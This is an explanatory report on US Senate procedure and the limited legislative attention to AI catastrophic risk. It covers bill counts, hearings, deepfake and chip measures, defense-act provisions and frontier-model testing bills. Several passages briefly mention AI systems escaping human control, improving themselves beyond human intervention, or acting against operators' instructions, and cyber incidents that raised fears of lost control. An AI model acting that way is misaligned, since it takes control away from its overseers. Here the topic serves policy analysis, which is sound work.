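# Why AI safety has received little legislative attention in the United States Senate

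## What AI safety legislation is, and how a bill moves through the Senate

As of 4 December 2026, the United States had no federal statute regulating the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems for the risk that they cause mass harm or escape human control. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), several bills and discussion drafts, some of them bipartisan, were circulating in Congress, but legislators had no clear consensus on which ideas could end up in a final law. Republicans had controlled both chambers for two years and had mostly focused on supporting innovation. Democrats had just won control of both chambers, starting in January 2027. In an Associated Press story carried by WFTV, a spokeswoman for Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer promised "comprehensive legislation" on the risks of AI to national security,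 workers and consumers. President Donald Trump, who can veto any bill they pass, has said repeatedly that AI needs little regulation.

### What counts as AI safety

People in Washington use "AI safety" loosely, for anything from a chatbot that harms a teenager to a machine that ends civilization. Congress has legislated little on AI safety in the narrower sense, which is preventing catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Catastrophic risk is the chance that an AI system causes or enables mass casualties or very large damage. Someone might use a model to build a weapon, or the system might act outside its operators' control. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland gave examples of both in a November 2026 video, reported in CBS News' *Sen. Van Hollen calls for legislative action to deal with "urgent matter"*. He asked for laws against AI-assisted bioweapons and cyberattacks, and he wanted Congress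 to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems train more capable AI systems until people can no longer intervene.

Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that would end humanity or permanently disempower it. A cyberattack that shuts down a region's hospitals would be catastrophic but not existential. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was describing existential risk when he told AP that AI companies themselves see a good chance that human life ends if they succeed in building superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks.

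AI safety legislation concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as the newest releases from OpenAI and Anthropic. Because the most capable models keep changing, drafters of bills need a threshold to define them, and they have used computing power, cost or the developer's revenue. One safety bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the House in June 2026. It would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict work on a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of pending proposals by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

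Congress has plenty of other AI business, and much of it competes with safety for the same committees and the same weeks.

| Issue | Concrete example |
|---|---|
| Deepfakes | The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Congress passed in 2025, prohibits people from publishing AI-generated intimate images of someone without consent |
| Jobs | A bill from Senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds would set up a commission on how Congress can support workers as AI changes the job market |
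| Data centers | A Warner bill would make data centers disclose their emissions and their use of energy and water |
| Chip exports | Congress may restrict sales of advanced AI chips abroad before the end of the year |
| Children's use of chatbots | A chatbot gives a child advice about self-harm |
| Copyright | A developer trains a model on novels without paying the novelists |
| Privacy | A developer trains a model on people's personal data without asking them |

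Advocates make much the same distinction. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations wrote to the Senate's leaders about "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding standards on advanced AI and listed child chatbot safety among the other measures that deserve attention.

Cybersecurity bills are hard to classify because the same bill can cover both ordinary harms and catastrophes. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making the operators and developers of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) liable for hacking incidents. Their bill would cover an agent that steals a customer list, which is an ordinary liability matter, as well as one that takes down a power grid. Politicians also tend to discuss safety alongside other AI issues. In his video, Van Hollen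 moved from bioweapons to electricity bills and privacy within a few sentences, so counting the senators who "talk about AI" is a poor way to estimate how many are working on safety.

### From the clerk's desk to the president's

A Senate bill usually goes from introduction to committee, then to the full Senate, the House of Representatives and the president, according to *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. Many bills skip a stage or take the stages in another order.

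Any senator can introduce a bill, and no one can stop them. The sponsor hands the text to the clerks on the Senate floor, who give it a number. Other senators may cosponsor the bill to show support, which commits them to very little. A bill can become law only during the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. Any AI safety bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and a senator will have to introduce it again.

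The bill is then referred to a committee. In the House, the Speaker can send one bill to several committees, but the Senate almost always sends it only to the committee with jurisdiction over the bill's predominant issue. Referral does not stop a bill by itself, but it determines which chair gets power over the bill. This matters a good deal for AI, which spans several committees' jurisdictions.

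Each committee receives far more bills than it can examine, and the chair decides which of them get formal attention. A chair who dislikes a bill, or has other priorities, can leave it off the schedule without a vote or an explanation. The chair risks little beyond annoying the bill's sponsor.

A chair who does take an interest will often begin with a hearing, at which invited witnesses from agencies, companies and interest groups speak briefly and then answer questions. Hearings attract the press and educate senators, but they do not advance a bill, and a bill can go forward without one. A bill advances at the markup, the meeting at which committee members vote on amendments and then on whether to report the bill (send it to the full Senate). A majority of the committee can defeat a bill there, but only by voting against it publicly. This seldom happens, because committees rarely hold a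 markup unless they expect a majority in favor.

A reported bill goes onto the Senate's calendar, a list of measures eligible for consideration, but many listed bills never come up. Senators cannot move to take up a measure that is not on the calendar, although the majority leader can ask for unanimous consent to do so (Rybicki 2017, *The Senate's Calendar of Business*).

In practice, the majority leader decides whether the Senate takes up a bill. Any senator may move to take one up, but the others generally defer to the leader. The Congressional Research Service's *Motions to Proceed to Consider Measures in the Senate* (2024) counted 866 such motions from 1979 to October 2024, and all but 52 came from the majority leader or apparently at his direction. The Senate adopted 18 of those 52, and only two of the measures became law. The leader faces few consequences for leaving a bill on the calendar,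 while calling up a contested one takes days that he could use for nominations or spending bills. Senators offered only 24 of these motions in the 2023–24 Congress, compared with an average of 38 per Congress.

The Senate takes up most measures by unanimous consent, a quicker process that needs no recorded vote as long as nobody objects. A single senator can therefore prevent this, often by placing a hold, which is advance notice to the party leader that the senator will object. Since 2011 the Senate has expected members to publish such objections within two days of session, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Holds" in the Senate*, so the senator risks at most a little publicity. After an objection, the leader can still advance the bill through a slower process, in which ending debate requires cloture, a vote that needs 60 of the 100 senators and takes days to complete. Forty-one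 senators can thus block a bill that 59 support. Once cloture succeeds, a simple majority can pass the bill.

The slow route can be fairly quick when enough senators support a bill, as with a recent one on data centers. In September 2026 Senator Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, and others introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would change federal permitting and protect electricity customers from some of the costs of data centers. Crowell & Moring reports that the Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance it.

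The House must then agree to the same text. Its majority leaders control the schedule far more firmly than Senate leaders do, and they can stop a Senate bill by never bringing it up. If the House passes a different version, the two chambers trade amendments or appoint a conference committee to negotiate a compromise, and either chamber can stop the bill at this stage by taking no further action.

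The president has 10 days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If he does neither, it becomes law without his signature, unless Congress has adjourned. A veto is the most visible way to stop a bill, because it is a public act for which voters can blame him. It is also very effective, because Congress rarely musters the two-thirds vote in each chamber needed to override it. Members therefore usually try to satisfy the president before they vote.

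The easy ways to stop a bill come early in the process and leave few traces. When a safety bill lapses in committee, the chair may have thought it dangerous or may never have read it, and the record looks the same either way. Explanations for the Senate's inaction therefore have to draw on other evidence, such as what the people who control the schedule have said and what they scheduled instead.

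### Who has held that power since 2023

The two of those people who matter most for AI are the majority leader and the chair of the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which handles much of technology policy.

| Congress | Years | Senate majority | Majority leader | Commerce chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118th | 2023–24 | Democratic | Chuck Schumer (New York) | Maria Cantwell (Washington) |
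| 119th | 2025–26 | Republican | John Thune (South Dakota) | Ted Cruz (Texas) |
| 120th | 2027–28 | Democratic | Chuck Schumer | To take office in January 2027 |

Senate Democrats chose Schumer over Van Hollen as majority leader for the 120th Congress in a closed-door vote on 1 December (NPR, *Senate Democrats pick Chuck Schumer to serve as majority leader*, 2026). By custom, the Commerce Committee chair would go to the committee's senior Democrat, who was Cantwell in 2025–26. Cruz, the outgoing chair, told the Associated Press that he hoped the two parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress.

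Democrats will need some Republican votes. Their new caucus has 56 members, according to Common Dreams, which is four short of the 60 needed for cloture. If every senator votes, it is 11 short of the 67 needed to override a veto.

### Must-pass bills and the lame-duck session

Sponsors can avoid most of these obstacles by attaching their proposal to a bill that Congress must pass. Senate rules generally allow floor amendments that are unrelated to the bill's subject. Akin Gump's *Lame Duck Agenda* (2024), a law firm's preview of the end of the 118th Congress, listed the must-pass items then pending: the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), disaster relief, and money to keep the government open after 20 December. A senator who could have stopped a free-standing safety bill with a quiet objection would have to hold up the defense bill to stop the same measure if it were attached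 to the NDAA.

An AI safety measure can pass as part of the defense bill only if lawmakers agree to add it and keep it in. The people who negotiate the final text come mostly from the committees with jurisdiction. A chair who declined to schedule a safety bill in March may therefore help negotiate the defense bill in December, and can drop the same language with as little explanation.

Much of this bargaining takes place in the lame-duck session, the weeks between a November election and the start of the new Congress on 3 January. Departing members, including those who lost their seats, still vote, and the outgoing majority still controls the schedule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Lame Duck Sessions of Congress, 1935-2024 (74th-118th Congresses)* (2026), Congress has held such a session after every election since 2000 and has used them to enact 49 regular spending acts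 and 26 stopgap ones, along with defense authorizations. Time is short, and members try to attach their favorite proposals to the few bills that are certain to pass. *Legislation Most Likely To Pass In Lame Duck Session* (Mangas, Bass and Frelinghuysen, 2024) predicted that Congress would consider whether each item must pass now or could wait for the next Congress, a test that puts proposals without a deadline at a disadvantage. Thune remains majority leader in the session under way in December 2026, so the Democrats' promises on AI cannot take effect until January.

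### Five measures of attention

Whether the Senate has paid "little attention" to AI safety depends on the measure. Bills introduced are the easiest to count but the weakest evidence, since a single senator can introduce any number of them. A hearing is stronger evidence because a committee chair must agree to spend time on it. A markup is stronger still because it requires the chair's agreement and, nearly always, a committee majority ready to vote yes.

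Floor time as a measure covers debate and votes, which the majority leader rations, and speeches, which he does not. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, who has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, did not need a bill on the calendar to call continued AI development "insane" on the floor in the first week of December. The fifth measure is laws. A law's title may not show that it covers AI, since the provision may be part of a defense act that runs to hundreds of pages.

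The measures can give opposite results. If 20 senators each introduce a safety bill and the chair who receives them schedules nothing, the subject scores 20 on the first measure and zero on the rest. A paragraph that negotiators add to the NDAA in December can become law with no bill, hearing or markup of its own. The count also depends on how the subject is defined. In the same week as Sanders's speech, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. The hearing would count toward any total for AI, but the senators were concerned that powerful chips might reach China, and that concern belongs under export controls.

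Some kinds of attention don't appear in any of the five totals. In 2023 Schumer formed a bipartisan working group on AI, which brought in technology executives and in 2024 recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing the technology and on safeguards. Three years after the group began, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado told the Associated Press that "there's a perception that we haven't done anything". A bill under private negotiation also isn't counted until a sponsor submits it to the clerks. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Days later, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that senators were still debating whether the commerce secretary should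 be able to demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

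## How much attention AI safety has had compared with other AI issues

Members of Congress introduce far more AI bills than they pass. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts 171 AI-related bills proposed in 2023 and 221 in 2024, nearly three times as many as in 2022. Four AI bills passed both chambers in 2024, or 1.8% of that year's proposals. The percentage is rough because a bill introduced in 2023 could still pass in 2024.

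Bills described as "AI-related" cover a wide range of subjects. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) includes a bill on verifying advertisers' identities and detecting fraudulent ads. The breadth of the term also explains why two accounts of the 118th Congress seem to contradict each other. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wrote in *The Cost of Congressional Inaction on AI Legislation* (2025) that all AI legislative efforts in that Congress had failed, whereas Stanford HAI found four that succeeded in 2024 alone. The Center was referring to comprehensive rules for AI, none of which passed.

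Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the newest edition, counts only enacted laws. It lists 25 AI laws in the United States for 2016 to 2025, the most of any G20 country. The previous edition listed 27 through 2024. The total fell because Stanford HAI changed its method, so a difference of two or three laws between editions means very little. State legislatures passed 150 AI laws in 2025 alone.

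The main weakness of these counts as a measure of attention to safety is that they treat a large omnibus act as one law, however many AI provisions it contains. The few provisions on catastrophic risk that Congress has enacted are in such acts, so the AI Index does not count them separately.

### What happened to 150 AI bills

Khan, Rushdi and Akengin collected 150 AI bills from Congress.gov, the official legislative website, covering 2017 to August 2025. They sorted the bills by subject and recorded each one's outcome to see where it stopped. They presented the results in *From Proposals to Enactment* at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference.

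| Outcome | Bills |
|---|---|
| No action after introduction | 26 |
| Stalled in a House or Senate committee | 89 |
| Placed on a calendar and left there | 13 |
| Expired without action | 14 |
| Declined | 1 |
| Passed | 3 |

None of the three bills that passed was about AI safety. Khan and colleagues report that 59.3% of the bills (89 of 150) stopped in committee. Their categories overlap somewhat, since a bill that gets no action after introduction is usually also in a committee. The categories also add up to 146, which leaves four bills unaccounted for.

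In the study's most quoted finding, 4.23% of AI bills reached a terminal outcome, compared with 6.25% of all bills. Khan and colleagues define this "action rate" as the number of bills passed or declined divided by the number proposed. But that formula gives 2.7% for AI bills, whether the four bills are divided by 150 or by 146.

The 4.23% must therefore have a different denominator, since six bills out of 150 would be 4.0% and seven would be 4.7%. With denominators up to 150, only 3 out of 71 and 6 out of 142 round to 4.23%. Khan and colleagues describe no group of 71 bills. The table's four categories of unfinished bills do add up to 142, so the calculation may have left out the finished bills by mistake. But the numerator would then be six, and the study lists only four finished bills. *Position*, a 2026 paper on the gap between AI development and regulation, repeats the 4.23% and doesn't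 give a denominator either. The better figure to use from this dataset is 2.7%.

*Position* also describes its analysis as covering all US AI-related bills introduced from 2017 to 2025, but its 150 bills are only a selection, at least by Stanford HAI's definition, which yields 392 bills for 2023 and 2024 alone. A different selection could easily have a different success rate.

The study's data don't establish that AI bills do worse than other bills. Only four of the 150 AI bills succeeded. Even if the 150 were a random sample of AI bills, which they are not, that result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 0.7% and 6.7%, a range that includes the 6.25% rate for bills in general.

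The figures also don't show that safety bills do worse than other AI bills. Three of 150 bills passed, or 2%. If 20 of the 150 had been safety bills, each with the same 2% chance of passing as the others, the probability that none passed would be about two in three, even if Congress had no particular reluctance about safety.

Khan and colleagues also used a logistic regression, a statistical model, to estimate how 12 features of a bill change the odds that it stalls. The features were eight subject categories, the chamber, the sponsor's party, whether the bill was bipartisan, and the number of sponsors. Only the number of sponsors appeared to matter, with a coefficient of 0.81 and a p-value of 0.027. Bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall, which Khan and colleagues attribute to the longer debate that a broad coalition may bring.

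The first of two reasons to doubt this result is statistical. When researchers test 12 features, one may look significant by luck. Khan and colleagues say they applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. That gives a threshold of about 0.004, and the p-value of 0.027 is above that. They might have corrected the p-values before reporting them, but then most of the other 11 should be at or near 1, and the highest is 0.83.

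The other reason is that members of Congress give up almost nothing by cosponsoring a bill, and more of them can sign on the longer it waits in committee. A long wait could therefore be the cause of a high number of cosponsors rather than the result.

A bill's subject did not predict whether it stalled. Apart from the number of sponsors, no feature had a p-value below 0.17, including the category for advanced AI. This is weak evidence that the subject makes no difference, because outcomes varied so little that the model would miss all but very large effects. The data also stop in August 2025, when the 119th Congress had 16 months left, so some bills that looked stalled were only waiting for action. The DEFIANCE Act, a deepfake bill that senators reintroduced in 2025, would have looked stalled that August, but it passed the Senate five months later.

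*The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, a follow-up on state legislatures by Khan, Akengin and colleagues, analyzed 1,419 state AI bills from 2017 to 2026. It used a two-step model to estimate first what gets a bill to a floor vote and then what turns it into law. Referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote, and support from both parties was the decisive factor at enactment. The second finding is hard to reconcile with the earlier one about sponsors, but it deserves more weight because it is based on nearly ten times as many bills. The paper also reports that states enact AI laws at eight times the federal rate. If the federal rate comes from the 2025 dataset, that ratio depends on three laws, and one more would have changed it considerably.

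### Hearings, speeches and the words members use

Congressional hearings on AI became common in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index counts 18 witnesses at AI-related hearings across both chambers in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Industry's share of the witnesses rose from 13% in the 2017–18 Congress to 37% in 2025, while government's share fell from 35% to 10% and universities' share fell from 26% to 15%.

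The House has heard more witnesses than the Senate on most subjects. Between 2017 and 2025 it heard 49 on national security and defense, compared with the Senate's 25, and 36 on finance and the economy, compared with the Senate's 3. The Senate came close in only a few areas, including general AI governance, on which it heard 53 witnesses and the House heard 60. Because the House has more than four times as many members, the Senate heard more witnesses per member on that subject.

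Stanford HAI's subject categories don't show how many of those 53 spoke about catastrophic risk. The 12 categories include energy, privacy, and user rights and protections, but none is catastrophic risk or loss of control. A witness who warned of human extinction and one who explained federal standards for AI procurement could both fall under general governance.

Word counts also don't separate AI safety from other AI issues. Stanford HAI found 136 mentions of AI in the committee reports of the 118th Congress, up 84% from the previous Congress. For floor proceedings, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes a search of the Congressional Record, the official transcript, for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". Each event counts once, so a speech that names AI 40 times adds one to the total, as does the reading of a bill that includes either phrase. Neither count uses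 "existential risk" or "superintelligence" as a search term. If one did, someone would still have to read the results, because senators call many things existential, including China and the national debt.

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, comes closest to counting the members who take the larger risks seriously. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. The post used one AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search for every member's public statements on AI, and another, GPT-4o, to score the statements on how seriously the member takes AGI, how much the member worries about a risk to humanity, and how far the member sees AI as a contest with China.

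About 20 members of Congress scored as taking AGI seriously. The post names seven senators, but it describes only three of the Senate's 100 members, Bernie Sanders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, without qualification as worried about safety. Elissa Slotkin and Pete Ricketts were concerned mainly about losing an AI race to China. Chris Murphy spoke more about jobs and spiritual effects, and Mike Rounds about AI uses that can be both civilian and military. The search found no substantial statement about AI from 151 members of the two chambers.

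These scores are noisy, as the author says, although he checked many of the quotations by hand and found few errors. A commenter who works in policy added that members' statements can be a poor guide to how they vote. The list is also already out of date, since it omits Van Hollen, who by November 2026 was calling for laws on catastrophic risk. It is best read as a description of Congress before the incidents of 2026.

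The survey found that most members in both parties who talked about AI brought up China, and that the most conservative members were the most likely to talk only about China. This finding is probably less sensitive to the scoring. Democrats made up the majority of the members most worried about a risk to humanity, but that group was too small to show much about the parties.

Even members who are worried about safety often focus on other issues. On 25 February 2026, Sanders gave a long floor speech on AI. Speaking about mass unemployment, he said he knew of nobody in Congress who was "even talking about this issue in a serious way" (Congressional Record, 2026).

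Some of the bluntest statements about AI risk have come from the House. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes several of them. Representative Jill Tokuda of Hawaii told a witness at a hearing that superintelligence is "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". At the same hearing, Representative Dusty Johnson of South Dakota said he suspected the testimony had scared many of the committee's members.

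By September 2026 such concerns had spread well beyond a handful of members. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reported that both parties were floating proposals after a series of cyber incidents raised fears that developers might lose control of frontier models. In November House members from both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already has more than two dozen members, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). As an informal group, the caucus cannot hold a markup, but it plans to help write and advance AI bills, assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond.

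### AI measures that did get votes

Senators have voted on other AI issues. In July 2025 they voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and they have passed or advanced measures on deepfakes, chips and data centers. Comparing safety bills with those measures gives a better idea of what the safety bills lack than the totals do.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act went through quickly. Ted Cruz wrote it with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The Senate first passed it in December 2024, without objection, but the House did not pass it before that Congress ended. The Senate passed it again in February 2025, the House followed in April by 409 to 2, and Trump signed it on 19 May. Besides making it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, it gives online platforms 48 hours to remove an image after a complaint. (Stanford HAI also credits the act with giving victims a right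 to sue, but that is what the DEFIANCE Act would add.)

The bill had several advantages. Teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them came to Washington to support it. Melania Trump campaigned for it, and Meta endorsed it. Cruz was the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, which handled the bill, and became the committee's chair in January 2025. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other civil liberties groups warned that platforms would take down lawful posts as a precaution, but no senator objected to the bill. Its burdens fall on people who post the images and on the platforms that host them, so a company that trains a frontier model but runs no such platform has little to do.

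The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people who made or shared them. Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois, its lead sponsor, chaired the Judiciary Committee when the Senate first considered it. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming blocked it in June 2024, arguing that it was too broad and could hold back innovation. The Senate passed it that July, but it lapsed when the House did not act. The Senate passed it again in January 2026 and sent it back to the House. According to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), that vote came after xAI's chatbot Grok had generated nonconsensual intimate images on a mass scale, along with child sexual abuse material.

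The Senate's version of the fiscal 2026 defense bill, which passed 77 to 20 in October 2025, included the GAIN AI Act. The act would have required chipmakers to offer their most advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against the provision, White House officials opposed it, and negotiators dropped it from the final text in December. The provision was one part of a very large bill, so the 77 votes are weak evidence of how many senators wanted it.

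A year later, the same fight resumed over the fiscal 2027 defense bill. Lau and colleagues report that, as of 1 December 2026, lawmakers were circulating language from four bills on chip exports. An updated version of one, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding restrictions to the defense bill's final text. Supporters could point to licensing records released in November, which showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers as of May, although none had shipped by then. The defense bill's final contents were still undecided in early December.

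The permitting bill from Capito, who chairs the Environment and Public Works Committee, is only partly an AI measure, because it covers many kinds of construction projects. It would have the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity, write the protections for customers of the grids that data centers use. The Senate voted 73 to 25 in November to advance the bill, but Crowell & Moring noted on 18 November that senators still had to work through amendments before a vote on final passage.

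Bills on children and chatbots address the harms with the most sympathetic victims. In September 2025, parents whose teenage sons had killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots testified before a Judiciary subcommittee that Hawley chairs. The next month, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors and require them to check users' ages. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, criticized the bill's bans as the wrong approach. A year later, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies still listed child chatbot safety among the measures they wanted Senate leaders to take up.

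| Measure | Visible victim | Senate committee | Vehicle | Organized opponents | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | People in intimate images, often teenagers | Commerce | Own bill, by unanimous consent | Civil liberties groups | People who post the images; platforms |
| DEFIANCE Act | People in sexual deepfakes | Judiciary | Own bill, by unanimous consent | One senator's objection in 2024, on behalf of innovation | People who make or share the images |
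| Chip-export limits | None; the concern is China's military and its AI industry | Banking | Annual defense bill | Nvidia; White House officials | Chipmakers and overseas data centers |
| Permitting bill | Households with rising electricity bills | Sponsor chairs Environment and Public Works | Own bill, with floor time | 25 senators voted against advancing it | Data centers, which would also gain from faster permits |
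| GUARD Act | Children and their parents | Judiciary | Own bill | Technology trade groups | Companies that run chatbots |

A visible victim helps a bill, but does not reliably distinguish the bills that succeed from those that do not. The Senate put chip-export limits in a defense bill even though there was no individual victim to point to. Grieving parents have testified in support of chatbot bills, yet those bills have moved more slowly than the deepfake bills. Safety bills are still at a disadvantage, because most of the people they would protect have not been harmed yet and never will be if the bills work. A senator trying to prevent a future pandemic has no counterpart to the mother of a dead teenager to introduce at a press conference.

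The sponsor's position seems to affect an AI bill's chances more than the choice of committee does. The Commerce Committee can move an AI bill when its chair wants to, as it did with the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Durbin and Capito each chaired a committee when the Senate first acted on their bills, and Cruz was the senior Republican on the committee that handled his. Senators in such posts can usually get their party's leader to listen to them. Most of the senators known for their concern about AI safety had no such power over the bills they cared about. Sanders, for example, was in the minority throughout 2025 and 2026 and had no seat on the Commerce Committee.

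Organized opposition did not stop the deepfake bills, whose critics were mostly civil liberties groups with little money and no senator willing to keep opposing the bills on their behalf. The opponents of chip limits included one of the world's most valuable companies and the White House, and in 2025 they won in private at the last stage, after the full Senate had passed the provision. A safety bill that placed obligations on large AI companies would probably attract similarly powerful opponents.

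AI safety bills differ most clearly from other AI bills in who bears the burden. None of the measures that passed the Senate or advanced there dictates how developers train or test models. They regulate people who misuse AI products, platforms that host the results, chipmakers that sell abroad, or data centers that draw power. The GUARD Act comes closest to regulating developers, but it covers only particular products for particular customers. A frontier safety bill typically gives developers duties that apply before anyone has been hurt, so the burden is certain and immediate, while the benefit is a lower probability of disaster.

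Five measures are too few to prove any of this, especially as their features overlap. The two deepfake bills both had sympathetic victims, well-placed sponsors and low costs for developers, so it is impossible to tell from them which of these was necessary. The comparison does show that the Senate can legislate on AI, and that its members don't find the technology too confusing to vote on.

### Catastrophic risk in the defense acts

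Congress has also enacted provisions on catastrophic risk itself, but they have drawn little attention. The first predates the wave of AI bills. In 2022 the two most senior members of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, Rob Portman (R-Ohio) and Gary Peters (D-Michigan), introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. Congress added the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2023, which became law in December 2022, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT.

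The act is one of very few federal statutes to use the term "existential risk", which it defines as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. It requires the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. The threats it lists include nuclear war, severe pandemics, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, and accidental or deliberate threats from emerging technologies, a category that includes AI. The act also calls for a federal strategy to meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe, and for an exercise to test that strategy.

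The research organization RAND carried out the assessment, which covered AI as one of six hazards, and published it in October 2024. The act therefore produced a report, which many reporting requirements do not. It placed no duty on AI companies and gave officials no power to stop one from releasing a dangerous model. Its planning provisions are mostly about feeding and sheltering people after a disaster.

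The second provision is specifically about AI. The defense act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, requires the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must study where advanced AI is heading, including systems that might approach or achieve AGI, and what American adversaries are doing in the field. It must then propose a policy for how the Pentagon should evaluate, adopt and govern systems more advanced than today's, and limit the risks.

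In this provision, Congress took the prospect of AGI seriously and wrote it into law, though many members had never mentioned it in public. The provision covers the Pentagon's own use of AI. It addresses both the risks of the technology and the desire to adopt it before a rival does, which suits the many members who think about AI mainly in terms of competition with China. It does not restrict what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can build, apart from any conditions the Pentagon later puts in its contracts.

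Both provisions resemble the successful AI measures in ways that free-standing safety bills usually don't. They cost private companies nothing, so companies had no reason to lobby. They were part of the defense act, so they didn't need a separate floor vote. They also asked for study and planning, which a skeptical senator can support without agreeing that the danger is real. This suggests that senators' discomfort with the subject of catastrophe is a smaller obstacle than the cost of a binding rule, but the evidence is weak because almost nobody had a reason to oppose such modest provisions.

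Two provisions in about four years is also a small number. The steering committee's findings are due to Congress on 31 January 2027, four weeks after the new Democratic majority takes over.

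## The bills on catastrophic risk and what each would require

The two defense-act provisions required nothing of AI companies, but the free-standing bills on catastrophic risk would impose requirements ranging from giving federal testers a model's code to stopping work on the model altogether. Members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI by mid-September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The bills that deal mainly with catastrophic risk differ most over who could stop a dangerous model and on what grounds.

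### Licensing proposals in 2023 and 2024

In 2023 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who led the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, held three hearings on AI in five months and published a framework for legislation. *The Landscape of US AI Legislation*, from the Center for AI Safety, summarizes the framework. Its main proposal was to require developers to get a license from an independent oversight body for any general-purpose AI system and for systems used in high-risk situations. It would also have made AI companies liable for harms such as deepfakes and election interference, and used export controls to keep frontier systems away from hostile countries.

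Licensing is a strong remedy because the developer has to wait for approval, and the model stays off the market while the regulator decides. But the framework was only an outline. It set no penalties and no threshold for which models it covered, and the Center for AI Safety noted that its details still had to be worked out. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed it at a hearing. Hawley complained at about the same time that "nothing is advancing" in the Senate.

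In April 2024, Mitt Romney of Utah, Jack Reed of Rhode Island, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Angus King of Maine proposed a narrower framework that dealt only with extreme risks, such as a frontier model helping someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon or carry out a cyberattack. In December 2024, they introduced it as a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models for those risks. The bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended about two weeks later, around the time Romney retired from the Senate.

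### Federal testing: the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. It covers any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition, and the total roughly measures the size of a training run. The secretary of energy could propose a different definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

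The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing program. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over what the program needs. This may include a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training that determine its output). A developer that refused could not release the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

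The program would estimate how likely each system is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control and the risk that a foreign adversary turns the system into a weapon, but also "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Loss of control is also defined broadly. It includes any system that behaves contrary to its operator's instructions, so a customer-service chatbot that grants a refund against company policy would fit the definition.

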